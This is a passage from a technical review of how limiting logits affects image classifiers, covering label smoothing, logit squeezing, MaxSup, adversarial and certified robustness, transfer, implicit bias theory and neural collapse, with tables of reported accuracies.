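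This is the teacher's logit gap, which is always finite. The table applies the result to the cat photograph, with the same example logits for the teacher and for the averaged network of Wu and colleagues.

| Target | Best gap, cat over dog | Best gap, cat over frog |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | unlimited | unlimited |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 2 | 5 |
| Softened as by Wu and colleagues, late in training | 1.1 | 2.6 |

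The paper argues that finite gaps make training smoother and so may improve robustness. One of its experiments nearly tests this by training networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacking them with AutoAttack.

| Training pictures and targets | Bound of 2 levels | Bound of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, one-hot (the teacher) | 72.4% | 42.5% |
| Adversarial, teacher's probabilities | 73.6% | 41.6% |
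| Unaltered, teacher's probabilities | 30.7% | 0.5% |

The students in the last two rows had the same finite gaps as their targets. The one trained without adversarial examples had almost no robustness at the usual bound, like some of the students that Goldblum and colleagues trained. Among networks trained on adversarial examples, replacing unlimited gaps with finite ones raised robustness by 1.2 points at the smaller bound and lowered it by 0.8 at the larger. If finite gaps were an important source of robustness, the student should have been more robust than its teacher at both bounds.

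The paper's main method aims to improve certified accuracy. It adds a second loss based on interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for every value in the network, layer by layer, to get guaranteed limits on the logit gaps. An earlier method, MTL-IBP, combines the same second loss with ordinary adversarial training on one-hot labels. Compared with MTL-IBP, using the teacher's targets raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.4% to 65.1% at a bound of 2 levels and from 35.4% to 35.8% at a bound of 8 levels. On TinyImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 27.7% to 28.2% at a bound of 1 level.

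These gains are consistent but small, and they could come from the teacher's information about similar classes as easily as from finite gaps. SortNet, a network whose design fixes its Lipschitz constant at 1, reached 40.4% at the bound of 8 levels, so restricting sensitivity directly helped more there than changing the targets.

No comparison in these studies varies the information about wrong classes while keeping the size of the gaps fixed. Better targets seem the more likely explanation of the benefit, especially since Seguin and colleagues' students lost most of their robustness when the teacher's logit values were reassigned to different classes. Limiting the gaps may still explain part of the benefit, because uniform smoothing helps a little despite carrying no information about the image. But narrowing the gaps cannot be the only way to get such gains, because Kanai and colleagues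 gained 1.4 points under AutoAttack by widening them on difficult images.

### Logit gaps and model complexity

Yin and Ruan (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, connect logits to a different problem, the loss of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training causes. They start from the Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of a network's complexity that depends on the function it computes and not on how its weights happen to be scaled. With cross-entropy, the norm is built from one number per picture,

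(average of the logits, weighted by the predicted probabilities) − (correct logit)

which Yin and Ruan square and average over the data. They then bound the norm using the largest gap, in either direction, between the correct logit and any other.

The bound can be very loose. For the cat photograph, the number is −0.45, while the largest gap is 5. Doubling all the logits doubles the largest gap to 10 but moves the number closer to zero, to −0.08, because the network becomes almost certain. On pictures that a network classifies correctly, larger logits can therefore go with a smaller norm, so the bound only weakly supports the idea that large logits make a network complex.

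Yin and Ruan's analysis relies on how much larger these gaps are, on average, on correctly classified training pictures than on misclassified ones. In small networks, they compared this measure with the difference in ordinary test loss between adversarial and standard training. A larger value went with a larger difference in loss after 10 epochs but a smaller difference after 1,000, so the same feature of the logits appears harmful early in training and helpful late.

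They therefore designed a penalty that is active only in the first epoch and towards the end of training. In practice, it controls how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread across the wrong classes. In the first epoch, it makes them more even for correctly classified images and less even for misclassified ones. Towards the end of training, it reverses both effects. A second version adds a form of adversarial logit pairing.

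Yin and Ruan tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with a million synthetic training images, using two network sizes and three kinds of adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images rose in all twelve comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in six and fell in six, with changes between −2.2 and +1.0 points. Four of the six increases came from the version with pairing and two from the penalty alone. The method recovers some ordinary accuracy but does not reliably add robustness. It is also not a test of small logits, because it never simply limits the logits.

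### The most robust networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, shows how much other changes have improved adversarial training. As of April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 entry was a wide 94-layer network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.7% under attack. The top CIFAR-100 entry, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), was trained with 50 million synthetic images and has 42.7% accuracy under attack.

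The leaderboard lists each entry's architecture and extra data but not its smoothing strength, so it can't be used to measure how much smoothing contributes. Pang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, trained without extra data, reached 54.4% under AutoAttack, about 19 points below the current leader. If smoothing adds no more to today's networks than the 0.8 points it added to theirs, it accounts for very little of that gap.

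Gains this small are also hard to verify. The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the leading network after training. It scored 75.3% under the standard AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.1% once the attack accounted for the added operation. This 2.2-point overestimate is larger than any gain Pang and colleagues measured from smoothing.

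## Whether limiting logits explains higher test accuracy

Accuracy on unaltered test images is measured without an attack, so gradient masking cannot inflate it. Gains on these images are therefore easier to trust than gains in robust accuracy. They are still hard to explain, because any method that limits the logits during training also changes other things. Comparing several kinds of limit helps to narrow down the cause.

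### Nine losses on ImageNet

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 50-layer networks on ImageNet with nine losses. They tuned the settings of each loss on held-out training images and averaged the results of eight networks per loss.

| Loss | What it does to the logits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one-hot targets | Sets no limit | 77.0% |
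| Squared error | Gives each logit a fixed target | 77.2% |
| Dropout before the last layer | Limits them indirectly | 77.5% |
| Label smoothing | Makes the best gap finite | 77.6% |
| Extra weight decay on the last layer | Limits them indirectly | 77.7% |
| Logit squeezing | Penalises their norm | 77.7% |
| Logit normalisation | Fixes their norm | 77.8% |
| Cosine softmax | Caps each logit | 77.9% |
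| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Sets no limit | 77.9% |

Cosine softmax computes each logit from the angle between an image's activations and the class template, ignoring the length of both. It then divides the cosine of that angle by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.05, no logit can exceed 20 plus a small constant that the network learns for each class.

All the alternatives except squared error were significantly more accurate than one-hot cross-entropy, by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. The gains also appeared on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set, where one-hot training gave 65.0% accuracy and the other losses gave 65.3% to 65.9%. Label smoothing did not improve test accuracy by fitting the training images less closely, since training accuracy was 93.6% with and without it.

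Combining label smoothing with squeezing gives some support to the idea that they raise accuracy for the same reason. On the held-out images, label smoothing raised accuracy from 79.9% to 80.4%, and squeezing raised it to between 80.4% and 80.5%. Using both gave 80.2% to 80.3%, slightly less than either alone. AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen changes to the training images, added almost as much to squeezing (0.6 points) as to one-hot training (0.7 points). Kornblith and colleagues infer that the losses that improve accuracy work in similar ways and that data augmentation works differently.

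The shared cause need not be a limit on the logits, however. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Its loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises and the others fall, so it has no minimum at finite logits. It still did as well as cosine softmax and slightly better than smoothing. We can't tell from this how large the logits became by the end of training, but a loss can improve accuracy without a finite optimum. Squared error has a finite optimum but brought no significant gain. Its best setting used widely separated targets of 60 for the correct logit and 0 for the others.

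Better calibration does not explain the gains either. The expected calibration error was 0.073 with one-hot training, 0.016 with label smoothing and 0.090 with squeezing. Squeezing had the worst calibration of all nine losses but was slightly more accurate than smoothing.

The networks also differed more than one would expect from their accuracies. Two networks that both misclassified an image were more likely to choose the same wrong class if they had been trained with the same loss. Even the two most similar networks gave different predictions for 13.9% of all validation images. The choice of loss had little effect on the first two-thirds of the layers, and clear differences appeared only from about the thirteenth of the sixteen blocks.

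### Limiting the features instead

A method that shrinks the logits may improve test accuracy by shrinking the features (the activations in the second-to-last layer). *Deconstructing the Regularization of BatchNorm* (Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) tested penalties on the logits and on the features.

Dauphin and Cubuk were trying to explain why batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, improves accuracy. They removed it and chose initial weights that kept the outputs from exploding at the start of training. The norms of the features and logits still grew much larger than in networks with batch normalisation, and a gap in accuracy appeared later in training. They then penalised either the squared norm of the logits, which is a form of logit squeezing, or the squared norm of the features.

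| Network | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without batch normalisation | 73.1% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| With batch normalisation | 75.7% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| Without it, logit squeezing | 76.0% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| Without it, penalty on features | 76.0% | 95.5% | 96.5% |

On ImageNet, either penalty more than made up for the missing batch normalisation. The improvement of 2.9 points is among the largest for any method that limits logits. On CIFAR-10, the penalties recovered only half of the lost accuracy. In a much stronger network that already used batch normalisation, squeezing raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 85.1%, and the penalty on features raised it to 85.2%. Dropout before the last layer gave 85.1%.

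When Dauphin and Cubuk varied the strength of the penalties, accuracy tracked the size of the features more closely than the size of the logits, although the results above seem to favour small logits. Among networks with similar logit norms, those with squeezing were much less accurate than those with batch normalisation, whereas networks with similar feature norms had about the same accuracy. Squeezing had to be strong enough to shrink the features before it worked well.

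Feature size is not a complete explanation either, because halving all the features and doubling all the templates would leave every logit and prediction unchanged. Like logit size, feature size can matter only through its effect on what the network learns. Dauphin and Cubuk similarly write that it matters how training reduces these quantities.

### Logit size at the start of training

In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) came closer to varying logit size alone. They multiplied the logits by a constant factor inside the loss, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature. A smaller factor normally also shrinks the initial values that enter softmax, but they chose the initial weights so that they could set the factor and the size of those values independently.

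In wide CIFAR-10 networks without batch normalisation, accuracy depended strongly on the factor but only weakly on initial logit size, except that very large initial logits led to poor accuracy. The best factor varied between architectures and was often far from 1. Image networks and a network that classified film reviews achieved good results with factors between 0.01 and 10. Very small factors sometimes gave the highest accuracy, but they made training slower and less stable.

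The variance of the logits at the end of training hardly depended on the factor, which suggests that the factor did not work by changing the network's final confidence. Agarwala and colleagues conclude that it affects accuracy by changing how training proceeds, and the next section discusses theories of that kind. Their experiment separates initial logit size from temperature, but neither it nor any of the other experiments on accuracy varies the size of the trained network's logits while keeping everything else the same.

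### Penalising the leading class

Label smoothing lowers the correct class's logit relative to the average, even when another class has a higher logit. Suppose that the photograph with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes actually shows a dog. The extra term in the smoothed loss is α times the difference between the dog logit and the mean logit, or 0.1 × (3 − 0.8) = 0.22. Training can reduce this term by lowering the dog logit, which is already too low.

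Zhou and colleagues split the term into two parts. The first part compares the correct logit with every logit below it, and contributes 0.24 here. They call it regularisation because it limits how far the correct logit exceeds the lower ones. The second part compares the correct logit with every logit above it, and contributes 0.1/10 × (3 − 5) = −0.02. They call it error amplification because it falls when the cat logit rises further above the dog logit. This second part is zero when the prediction is correct.

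Their method, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit instead of the correct one:

MaxSup loss = one-hot cross-entropy + α(z_max − z̄)

For the misclassified dog, this penalises the cat logit. The table shows how strongly one training step pushes each logit at α = 0.1, treating the logits as variables that can change independently.

| Loss | Push on dog (correct) | Push on cat (leading) | Narrowing of cat's lead |
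|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot cross-entropy | +0.886 | −0.841 | 1.73 |
| Label smoothing | +0.796 | −0.831 | 1.63 |
| MaxSup | +0.896 | −0.931 | 1.83 |

"Error amplification" therefore somewhat overstates the effect. When the network misclassifies an image, label smoothing still corrects the mistake, but about 6% more slowly than one-hot training, while MaxSup corrects it about 6% faster. When the network is right, the largest logit is the correct one, so MaxSup is identical to label smoothing and both have the same best gap, 9.1 on ImageNet at α = 0.1. Any difference between them must start with training images that the network misclassifies.

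Zhou and colleagues tested the parts separately on ImageNet with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer.

| Addition to one-hot cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.21% |
| Label smoothing | 75.91% |
| Only the part for logits below the correct one | 75.98% |
| Only the part for logits above the correct one | 73.63% |
| Only the gap to the largest logit | 73.69% |
| MaxSup | 76.12% |

Nearly all the benefit of smoothing comes from limiting how far the correct class's logit rises above the others. Removing the part of smoothing that amplifies errors raises accuracy by only 0.07 points. Testing that part on its own lowers accuracy by about half a point, but the test makes it much stronger than it is in ordinary smoothing. Smoothing adds up the gaps between the correct logit and the logits above it, then divides by the number of classes, 1,000, whereas the test divides by the number of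 logits above the correct one. If there is only one such logit, the error-amplifying part is 1,000 times as strong in the test.

The small differences in this table are weak evidence on their own, but Zhou and colleagues also repeated the main comparison, with α rising from 0.1 to 0.2 during training. Accuracy averaged 74.39% with one-hot targets, 76.08% with smoothing and 76.49% with MaxSup, with standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.19 points. MaxSup's advantage over smoothing is probably real, although smoothing achieves about four-fifths of MaxSup's gain over one-hot targets.

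Convolutional networks gave similar results on ImageNet.

| Network | One-hot | Smoothing | MaxSup | Logit squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.09% | 69.54% | 69.96% | 68.48% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.41% | 76.91% | 77.69% | 76.73% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.96% | 77.37% | 78.18% | 77.20% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.40% | 71.61% | 72.08% | 71.13% |

MaxSup was the most accurate method on all four networks, and again when Zhou and colleagues trained the same architectures on CIFAR-100. It did not help with corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the error rate was 36.2% with MaxSup, 35.9% with label smoothing and 35.4% with one-hot training.

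Squeezing also limits the largest logit, but it lowered the accuracy of two of the four ImageNet networks. With a shorter training schedule, it lowered the accuracy of all four, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. A low maximum logit is therefore not enough to improve accuracy. However, Kornblith and colleagues had found a gain of 0.7 points after tuning the strength of squeezing, and Zhou and colleagues say that penalties on the norm are often very sensitive to such settings. MaxSup's results support penalising the gap between the maximum logit and the average logit, particularly when the leading class is wrong. They provide no evidence about the maximum logit's absolute level, because the penalty depends only on that gap.

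### Class separation and transfer

If smaller logits improved what a network learns in general, its features should also be more useful for other tasks. To test this, Kornblith and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained simple linear classifiers on the features to recognise other kinds of image. They also measured class separation, defined as

1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance between any two images)

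where the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two images' features. A value of 1 would mean that the features of all images of a class point in the same direction.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | CIFAR-10 | Food | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 92.4% | 74.6% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 91.6% | 72.7% | 54.8% |
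| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.43 | 91.7% | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 77.7% | 0.60 | 90.2% | 68.1% | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 89.9% | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 82.2% | 39.8% | 15.3% |

One-hot training gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the most useful features for most other tasks. Across the nine losses, greater class separation correlated with worse transfer (rank correlation −0.93). The tight clusters that Müller and colleagues saw in smoothed networks are a mild case of this pattern. Sigmoid cross-entropy separated the classes about as much as smoothing did, so the effect does not require a loss that is minimised at finite logits.

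Changing the temperature of cosine softmax shows the trade-off within one method. A higher temperature lowers the cap on the logits.

| Temperature | Cap on the logits, before the class constant | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 74.9% | 0.24 | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 77.0% | 0.36 | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 25 | 77.6% | 0.56 | 45.1% |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 77.6% | 0.77 | 25.7% |

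Lowering the cap from 100 to 25 raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.7 points, which is some of the better evidence that limiting the logits helps. Halving the cap from 25 brought no further gain, while accuracy at identifying car models kept falling. Changing the temperature also changes the gradients, so the cap may not be what improved accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues partly compensated for this by multiplying the loss by the temperature.

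They suggest that networks with high class separation overfit to the training classes, not to the training images. When they trained a new linear classifier for the ImageNet classes on 40,000 validation images, the features from one-hot training did worst. Label smoothing improved accuracy on cat and dog breeds, the main exception among the transfer tasks, from 92.0% to 92.9%. This fits the explanation because 25 of the 37 breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes.

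The trade-off mattered little when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on the new task, because retraining changes the late layers, where the effects of the losses differ. Average accuracy over eight tasks was 86.2% for networks first trained with one-hot labels, 86.3% with smoothing and 86.2% with squeezing.

Zhou and colleagues' results do not follow the same simple pattern. They measured the features of 50-layer networks on ImageNet validation images and tested transfer to CIFAR-10 twice. In the second test, they searched a wider range of settings for the linear classifier and did not include squeezing.

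| Method | Distance within a class | Class separation | CIFAR-10, first test | CIFAR-10, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot cross-entropy | 0.331 | 0.445 | 81.4% | 91.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.254 | 0.461 | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 0.314 | 0.602 | 72.4% | – |
| MaxSup | 0.300 | 0.497 | 81.0% | 91.0% |

In the first test, MaxSup almost matched one-hot training, while smoothing and squeezing did 7 to 9 points worse. Much of this difference came from the settings of the linear classifier. In the second test, which searched more of these settings, smoothing was only 1.6 points behind one-hot training, closer to the 0.8 points that Kornblith and colleagues found. Smoothing lowered accuracy more on other datasets. On flowers, accuracy was 91.0% with one-hot training, 84.8% with smoothing and 88.8% with MaxSup. On birds, it was 70.2%, 64.5% and 67.3%. MaxSup therefore recovered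 about half to two-thirds of the accuracy lost to smoothing on these two datasets.

Class separation cannot explain these differences in transfer, because MaxSup separates the classes more than smoothing does and still transfers better. Zhou and colleagues attribute MaxSup's better transfer to the variation it preserves within each class, but squeezing preserves even more on validation images and transfers much worse. Logit size does not explain the differences either, because all three methods limit the logits, and smoothing and MaxSup have the same target gap on every correctly classified training image at a given α.

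Small logits at the start of training can also affect transfer. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) divided the logits by a high temperature during training, so that softmax initially received small values. To reduce the loss, the networks had to enlarge their logits quickly, and they did so mainly along a few directions. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, the logits varied noticeably in 128 independent directions, down from 947 in the ordinary network. On images from a different dataset, the final layer's accuracy was 22% below that of the best layer, compared with 5% in the ordinary network.

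Masarczyk and colleagues found this pattern even where accuracy on the original task was similar. But they treat a high temperature and small initial logits as equivalent. Agarwala and colleagues separated the two and found that accuracy depended mainly on temperature. A similar experiment on transfer would show whether the small initial logits or the temperature narrows the features.

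## How a limit on logits changes the solution that training finds

In a simpler model, a linear classifier for two classes, we can separate the size of the logits from the predictions. This classifier has one weight vector, w, and one logit, z, which is the dot product of w and the input. If we count z as positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong, it plays the role of the logit gap. Changing the length of w rescales the logits without changing any prediction, because the decision boundary depends only on the direction of w.

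### Training without a limit

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, examine what happens when nothing limits the logits. They assume that the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. The loss for one example is log(1 + exp(−z)), the two-class form of cross-entropy. They prove that after many steps of gradient descent,

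w ≈ ŵ · log(number of steps)

where ŵ is the shortest list of weights that gives every training example a logit of at least 1. The weights grow forever, but slowly: if a thousand steps bring them to a certain length, doubling it takes about a million. Their direction approaches that of ŵ, which is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

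This happens because an example with logit z contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−z). If two examples have logits of 5 and 10, the first contributes 148 times as much as the second. Once the weights have doubled in length, the logits are 10 and 20, and the first contributes 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary have much effect on the weights, and training moves the boundary away from them.

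The direction settles much more slowly than the training loss falls, so the boundary can keep improving when the training loss is close to zero, even while the test loss rises. If the photograph with logits of 5 for cat and 3 for dog shows a dog, its loss is 2.17. Doubling all the logits raises the loss to 4.02 without changing the prediction. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows without limit.

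They observed the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

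The norm of the weights doubled and the validation loss more than doubled, yet the error fell by 3.5 percentage points. Generalisation can therefore improve while logits grow. The table is weaker evidence that a wider margin helps, because nearly all of the improvement came while the network was still learning its last training images. After epoch 400, the error fell by only 0.2 points.

The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the pattern of active units has stopped changing. It also depends on the optimiser. In a small example, Adam led to a different boundary from plain gradient descent. Lyu and Li (2020) extended the result to a broader class of deep networks. According to *Position* (2026), they also saw margins grow relative to the size of the weights in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR.

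### Margins relative to scale

A wide margin is useful because of generalisation bounds, theorems that limit the test error by using quantities measured on the training data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses such bounds to explain why the maximum-margin separator tends to do well on new examples. For deep networks, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove a bound that, leaving out logarithmic factors and a small statistical term, has the form

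test error ≤ (share of training examples with a gap below γ) + C · R / (γ · n)

Here n is the number of training examples, C depends on the size of the inputs, and γ is any positive threshold. R measures the scale of the network and is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, times a correction factor.

Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both R and every logit gap, so the bound at the doubled threshold is unchanged. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound without R would not be valid, because rescaling the weights could make the gaps arbitrarily large.

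Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A network that has memorised random labels cannot predict new ones, so a useful measure should differ between the two networks. The raw gaps on the training images had similar distributions in both, but once divided by the network's scale, they were clearly smaller with random labels. During training, the product of the Lipschitz constants kept growing after the difference between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing the product by the gaps removed this growth. Weight decay did not visibly change the normalised gaps.

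The same ratio of logit gap to sensitivity determines the certified radius of a robust network. If it also determines how well a network generalises, then limiting the logits can help only by changing the decision boundary, not merely by making the logits smaller.

### A finite target for every example

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, work out how the boundary changes in a linear classifier. They use the loss

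(1 − α) · log(1 + exp(−z)) + α · f(z)

where f is any convex penalty that treats positive and negative logits alike. Label smoothing is one case. The squared penalty f(z) = z², which they use in their experiments, is a simple form of logit squeezing.

The first term falls as z grows, and the penalty eventually rises faster than it falls, so the total is lowest at a finite logit. For the squared penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives

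2αz(1 + exp(z)) = 1 − α

The solution is about 2.8 at α = 0.01 and 1.1 at α = 0.1. With two classes, label smoothing at the same strengths has targets of 5.3 and 2.9. Every training example has the same target, and the gradient from an example beyond it moves the weights to bring that example back towards the target. Without a penalty, the gradient from a correctly classified example never has this effect.

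A linear classifier usually cannot give every example exactly the target logit, so training gathers the logits around it as tightly as possible. Let μ be the mean of the logits, σ their standard deviation and r the ratio σ/μ. Lengthening the weights multiplies μ and σ by the same factor, so r depends only on the direction. Near the target, the loss is roughly a squared distance (z − a)², where a is the target. Its average is

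σ² + (μ − a)²

For a given direction, the best length puts the mean at a/(1 + r²) and leaves a loss of a²r²/(1 + r²). With r = 0.5, the mean is 0.8a and the loss is 0.2a². With r = 0.25, the mean is 0.94a and the loss is 0.06a². The loss increases with r, so the best direction is the one with the smallest r, whatever the target. The length then moves the cluster close to the target.

This argument is exact for a squared loss. Beck and colleagues prove that it is also exact for any convex loss with a single minimum if the data are Gaussian. The mean and the spread then determine the average loss, and a wider spread with the same mean can only raise it.

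The direction with the smallest r is Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936. With the signs of one class's inputs flipped, it is the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix times their mean. If the features vary independently, each feature's weight is proportional to its mean divided by its variance, as in the most accurate classifier in Goibert and Dohmatob's example. On such data, a fixed penalty on the logits should lead towards the most accurate boundary rather than the most robust one.

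Adding the penalty changes the solution from the maximum-margin separator, which depends only on the training examples nearest to the boundary, to Fisher's discriminant, which depends on the average and spread of all the examples. With more than two classes, each class has its own target at a corner of a regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. This arrangement matches the clusters that Müller and colleagues had observed in networks trained with label smoothing.

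### The strength of the penalty

If the best direction does not depend on the target, it should not depend on the strength of the penalty either. Beck and colleagues checked this with 1,500 artificial examples that had 1,000 features each, using noise from distributions with more extreme values than a Gaussian. The direction of the weights jumped when α went from zero to a positive value and then stayed almost constant, while their length kept changing with α. Among positive values of α, the direction changed less when the noise was closer to Gaussian and when the penalty was stronger.

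Since accuracy depends only on the direction, classifiers with very different logit sizes had almost the same accuracy. This comparison separates logit size from its side effects more cleanly than the experiments on deep networks do. The penalty matters because it changes which boundary training finds, and the final size of the logits is mostly a by-product of the penalty's strength.

The jump appears only if training lasts long enough. With a very weak penalty, the classifier can first overfit, as it would with no penalty, and move to the new solution much later. This delayed improvement on test data is known as grokking, and the delay grows without limit as α approaches zero.

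### Half as many examples, under strict conditions

Beck and colleagues analyse data in which a single direction carries the signal. Each input is the signal, with a plus or minus sign for its class, plus random noise. They first assume that the noise is at right angles to the signal, so the signal is identical in all examples of a class. In the limit of many features and examples, perfect test accuracy then requires more than two examples per feature without a penalty, but only more than one with it. For 1,000 features, the penalty lowers the threshold from about 2,000 examples to about 1,000.

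With fewer than two examples per feature, a linear classifier can separate random points whatever their labels. Many sets of weights can then fit the training set by using the noise, and the maximum-margin separator is one of them. With the penalty, weights that use only the signal can give every training example exactly the target logit, which achieves the lowest possible loss. No other weights achieve this as long as there are more examples than features. This threshold does not depend on the kind of penalty or its strength. Ordinary weight decay does not have this effect, because it does not set a target logit for each example.

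In real data, the signal usually varies too, so accuracy is no longer perfect, and whether the penalty helps depends on the amount of noise at right angles to the signal. If this noise doubles, the penalised classifier halves its weights on those features, so its logits and accuracy stay the same. At 0.7 features per example, the unpenalised classifier's accuracy falls towards chance as this noise grows. The penalty therefore improves accuracy only when there is enough of this noise, and reduces it when there is less.

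Beck and colleagues also tested the predictions on real images. They used the second-to-last layer of a frozen ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, to compute features of CIFAR-10 images. They then trained a linear classifier on these features with a squared penalty on the logits. Accuracy jumped when they added the penalty and levelled off as they strengthened it, although it varied more at small strengths than it would on Gaussian data. When they artificially enlarged the part of the features that did not separate the class means, the change hurt the unpenalised classifier badly and the penalised one much less.

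Freezing the network leaves out a large part of what label smoothing and squeezing do, because the penalty also changes the features when the whole network trains. Full networks are also more sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the theory suggests, as the mixed results of squeezing on ImageNet showed. Beck and colleagues name training the features and the classifier together as the main open problem.

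### Whether all losses lead to the same geometry

Neural collapse theory makes the opposite simplification by treating the features of every training picture as free variables, on the assumption that a large enough network can produce any features it needs. Papyan, Han and Donoho observed in 2020 that late in training, the features of each class converge towards a single point. These points end up equally far apart and as widely separated as possible, and each class's template lines up with its point.

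In *Are All Losses Created Equal*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2022; not the group that developed MaxSup) prove that this arrangement is the only optimum for several losses, including one-hot cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss, which gives less weight to pictures that the network already classifies well. Earlier work had covered squared error. For a given gap between the correct logit and the average of the others, all three losses are lowest when the wrong-class logits are equal. The optimal features for the three losses therefore differ only in rotation and scale. The proof includes weight decay on both features and templates, without which they would grow without limit under one-hot cross-entropy.

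If the geometry is the same, label smoothing should make no difference to a network that reaches the optimum. Zhou and colleagues trained networks of four widths on CIFAR-10 with each of the four losses, for different lengths of time. The widest network, trained for 800 epochs, reached nearly the same test accuracy with every loss. With narrower networks or shorter training, the accuracies differed noticeably. They conclude that one loss outperforms another only because training has not reached the optimum. They did not examine robustness or transfer to other tasks. The theory describes only training pictures, so the similar accuracy on test pictures is an empirical finding.

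Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, solve the same kind of model exactly. Their solution implies that the best logit gap is

log(1 + K(1 − α − c)/(α + c))

where c depends on the number of classes, the number of training pictures and the strength of weight decay. This is the earlier formula for label smoothing with α + c in place of α, so in this model weight decay acts as additional smoothing. With ten classes and c = 0.01, the best gap is 6.9 for one-hot targets and 5.1 for smoothing at 0.05. Raising c to 0.06 gives one-hot training a gap of 5.1 too. The two methods differ in Beck and colleagues' linear classifiers, where the features are fixed and cannot adapt.

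Guo and colleagues also prove that smoothing makes the loss surface around the optimum better conditioned. Its curvature differs less between directions, which usually lets gradient descent converge faster. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (also photographs in ten classes), networks trained with smoothing collapsed sooner and more completely, had smaller features and templates, and made fewer test errors. The results changed little across smoothing strengths from 0.02 to 0.8, which resembles the plateau in the linear theory.

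Guo and colleagues still found an advantage for smoothing after 800 epochs, whereas Zhou and colleagues' widest networks showed almost none. Guo and colleagues trained networks of standard width without data augmentation, so they may not have met the conditions under which all losses perform alike. They suggest that smoothing generalises better because it spreads the classes evenly while shrinking each class proportionally less. But this is a correlation between two measures of collapse, and they did not vary one while holding the other fixed.

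### Label noise, faster training and better estimates

Another explanation for the benefit of smoothing starts from mislabelled training examples rather than the size of the logits. If some photographs of cats carry the label "dog", a one-hot target pushes the network to be certain of the wrong label, and a smoothed target pushes less hard. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) credits Lukasik and colleagues (2020) with the idea that smoothing partly corrects the labels and also shrinks the weights. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) likewise compares smoothing to methods that adjust the loss to allow for wrong labels.

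This account overlaps with the theory of finite targets, because shrinking the weights also limits the logits. The account predicts that smoothing should help more when more labels are wrong, but only up to a point. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* cites later work by Wei and colleagues, who found that smoothing flattens the predicted probabilities too much when label noise is high, which can make the network less resistant to that noise.

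*Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation based on optimisation. Each training step uses only a few examples, so its gradient varies randomly around the average over all the data. Xu and colleagues prove that mixing in a second label can reduce this variation. In their analysis, making the target gradient size ten times smaller multiplies the number of steps needed by 10,000 with one-hot labels, but by only 100 with suitable smoothing.

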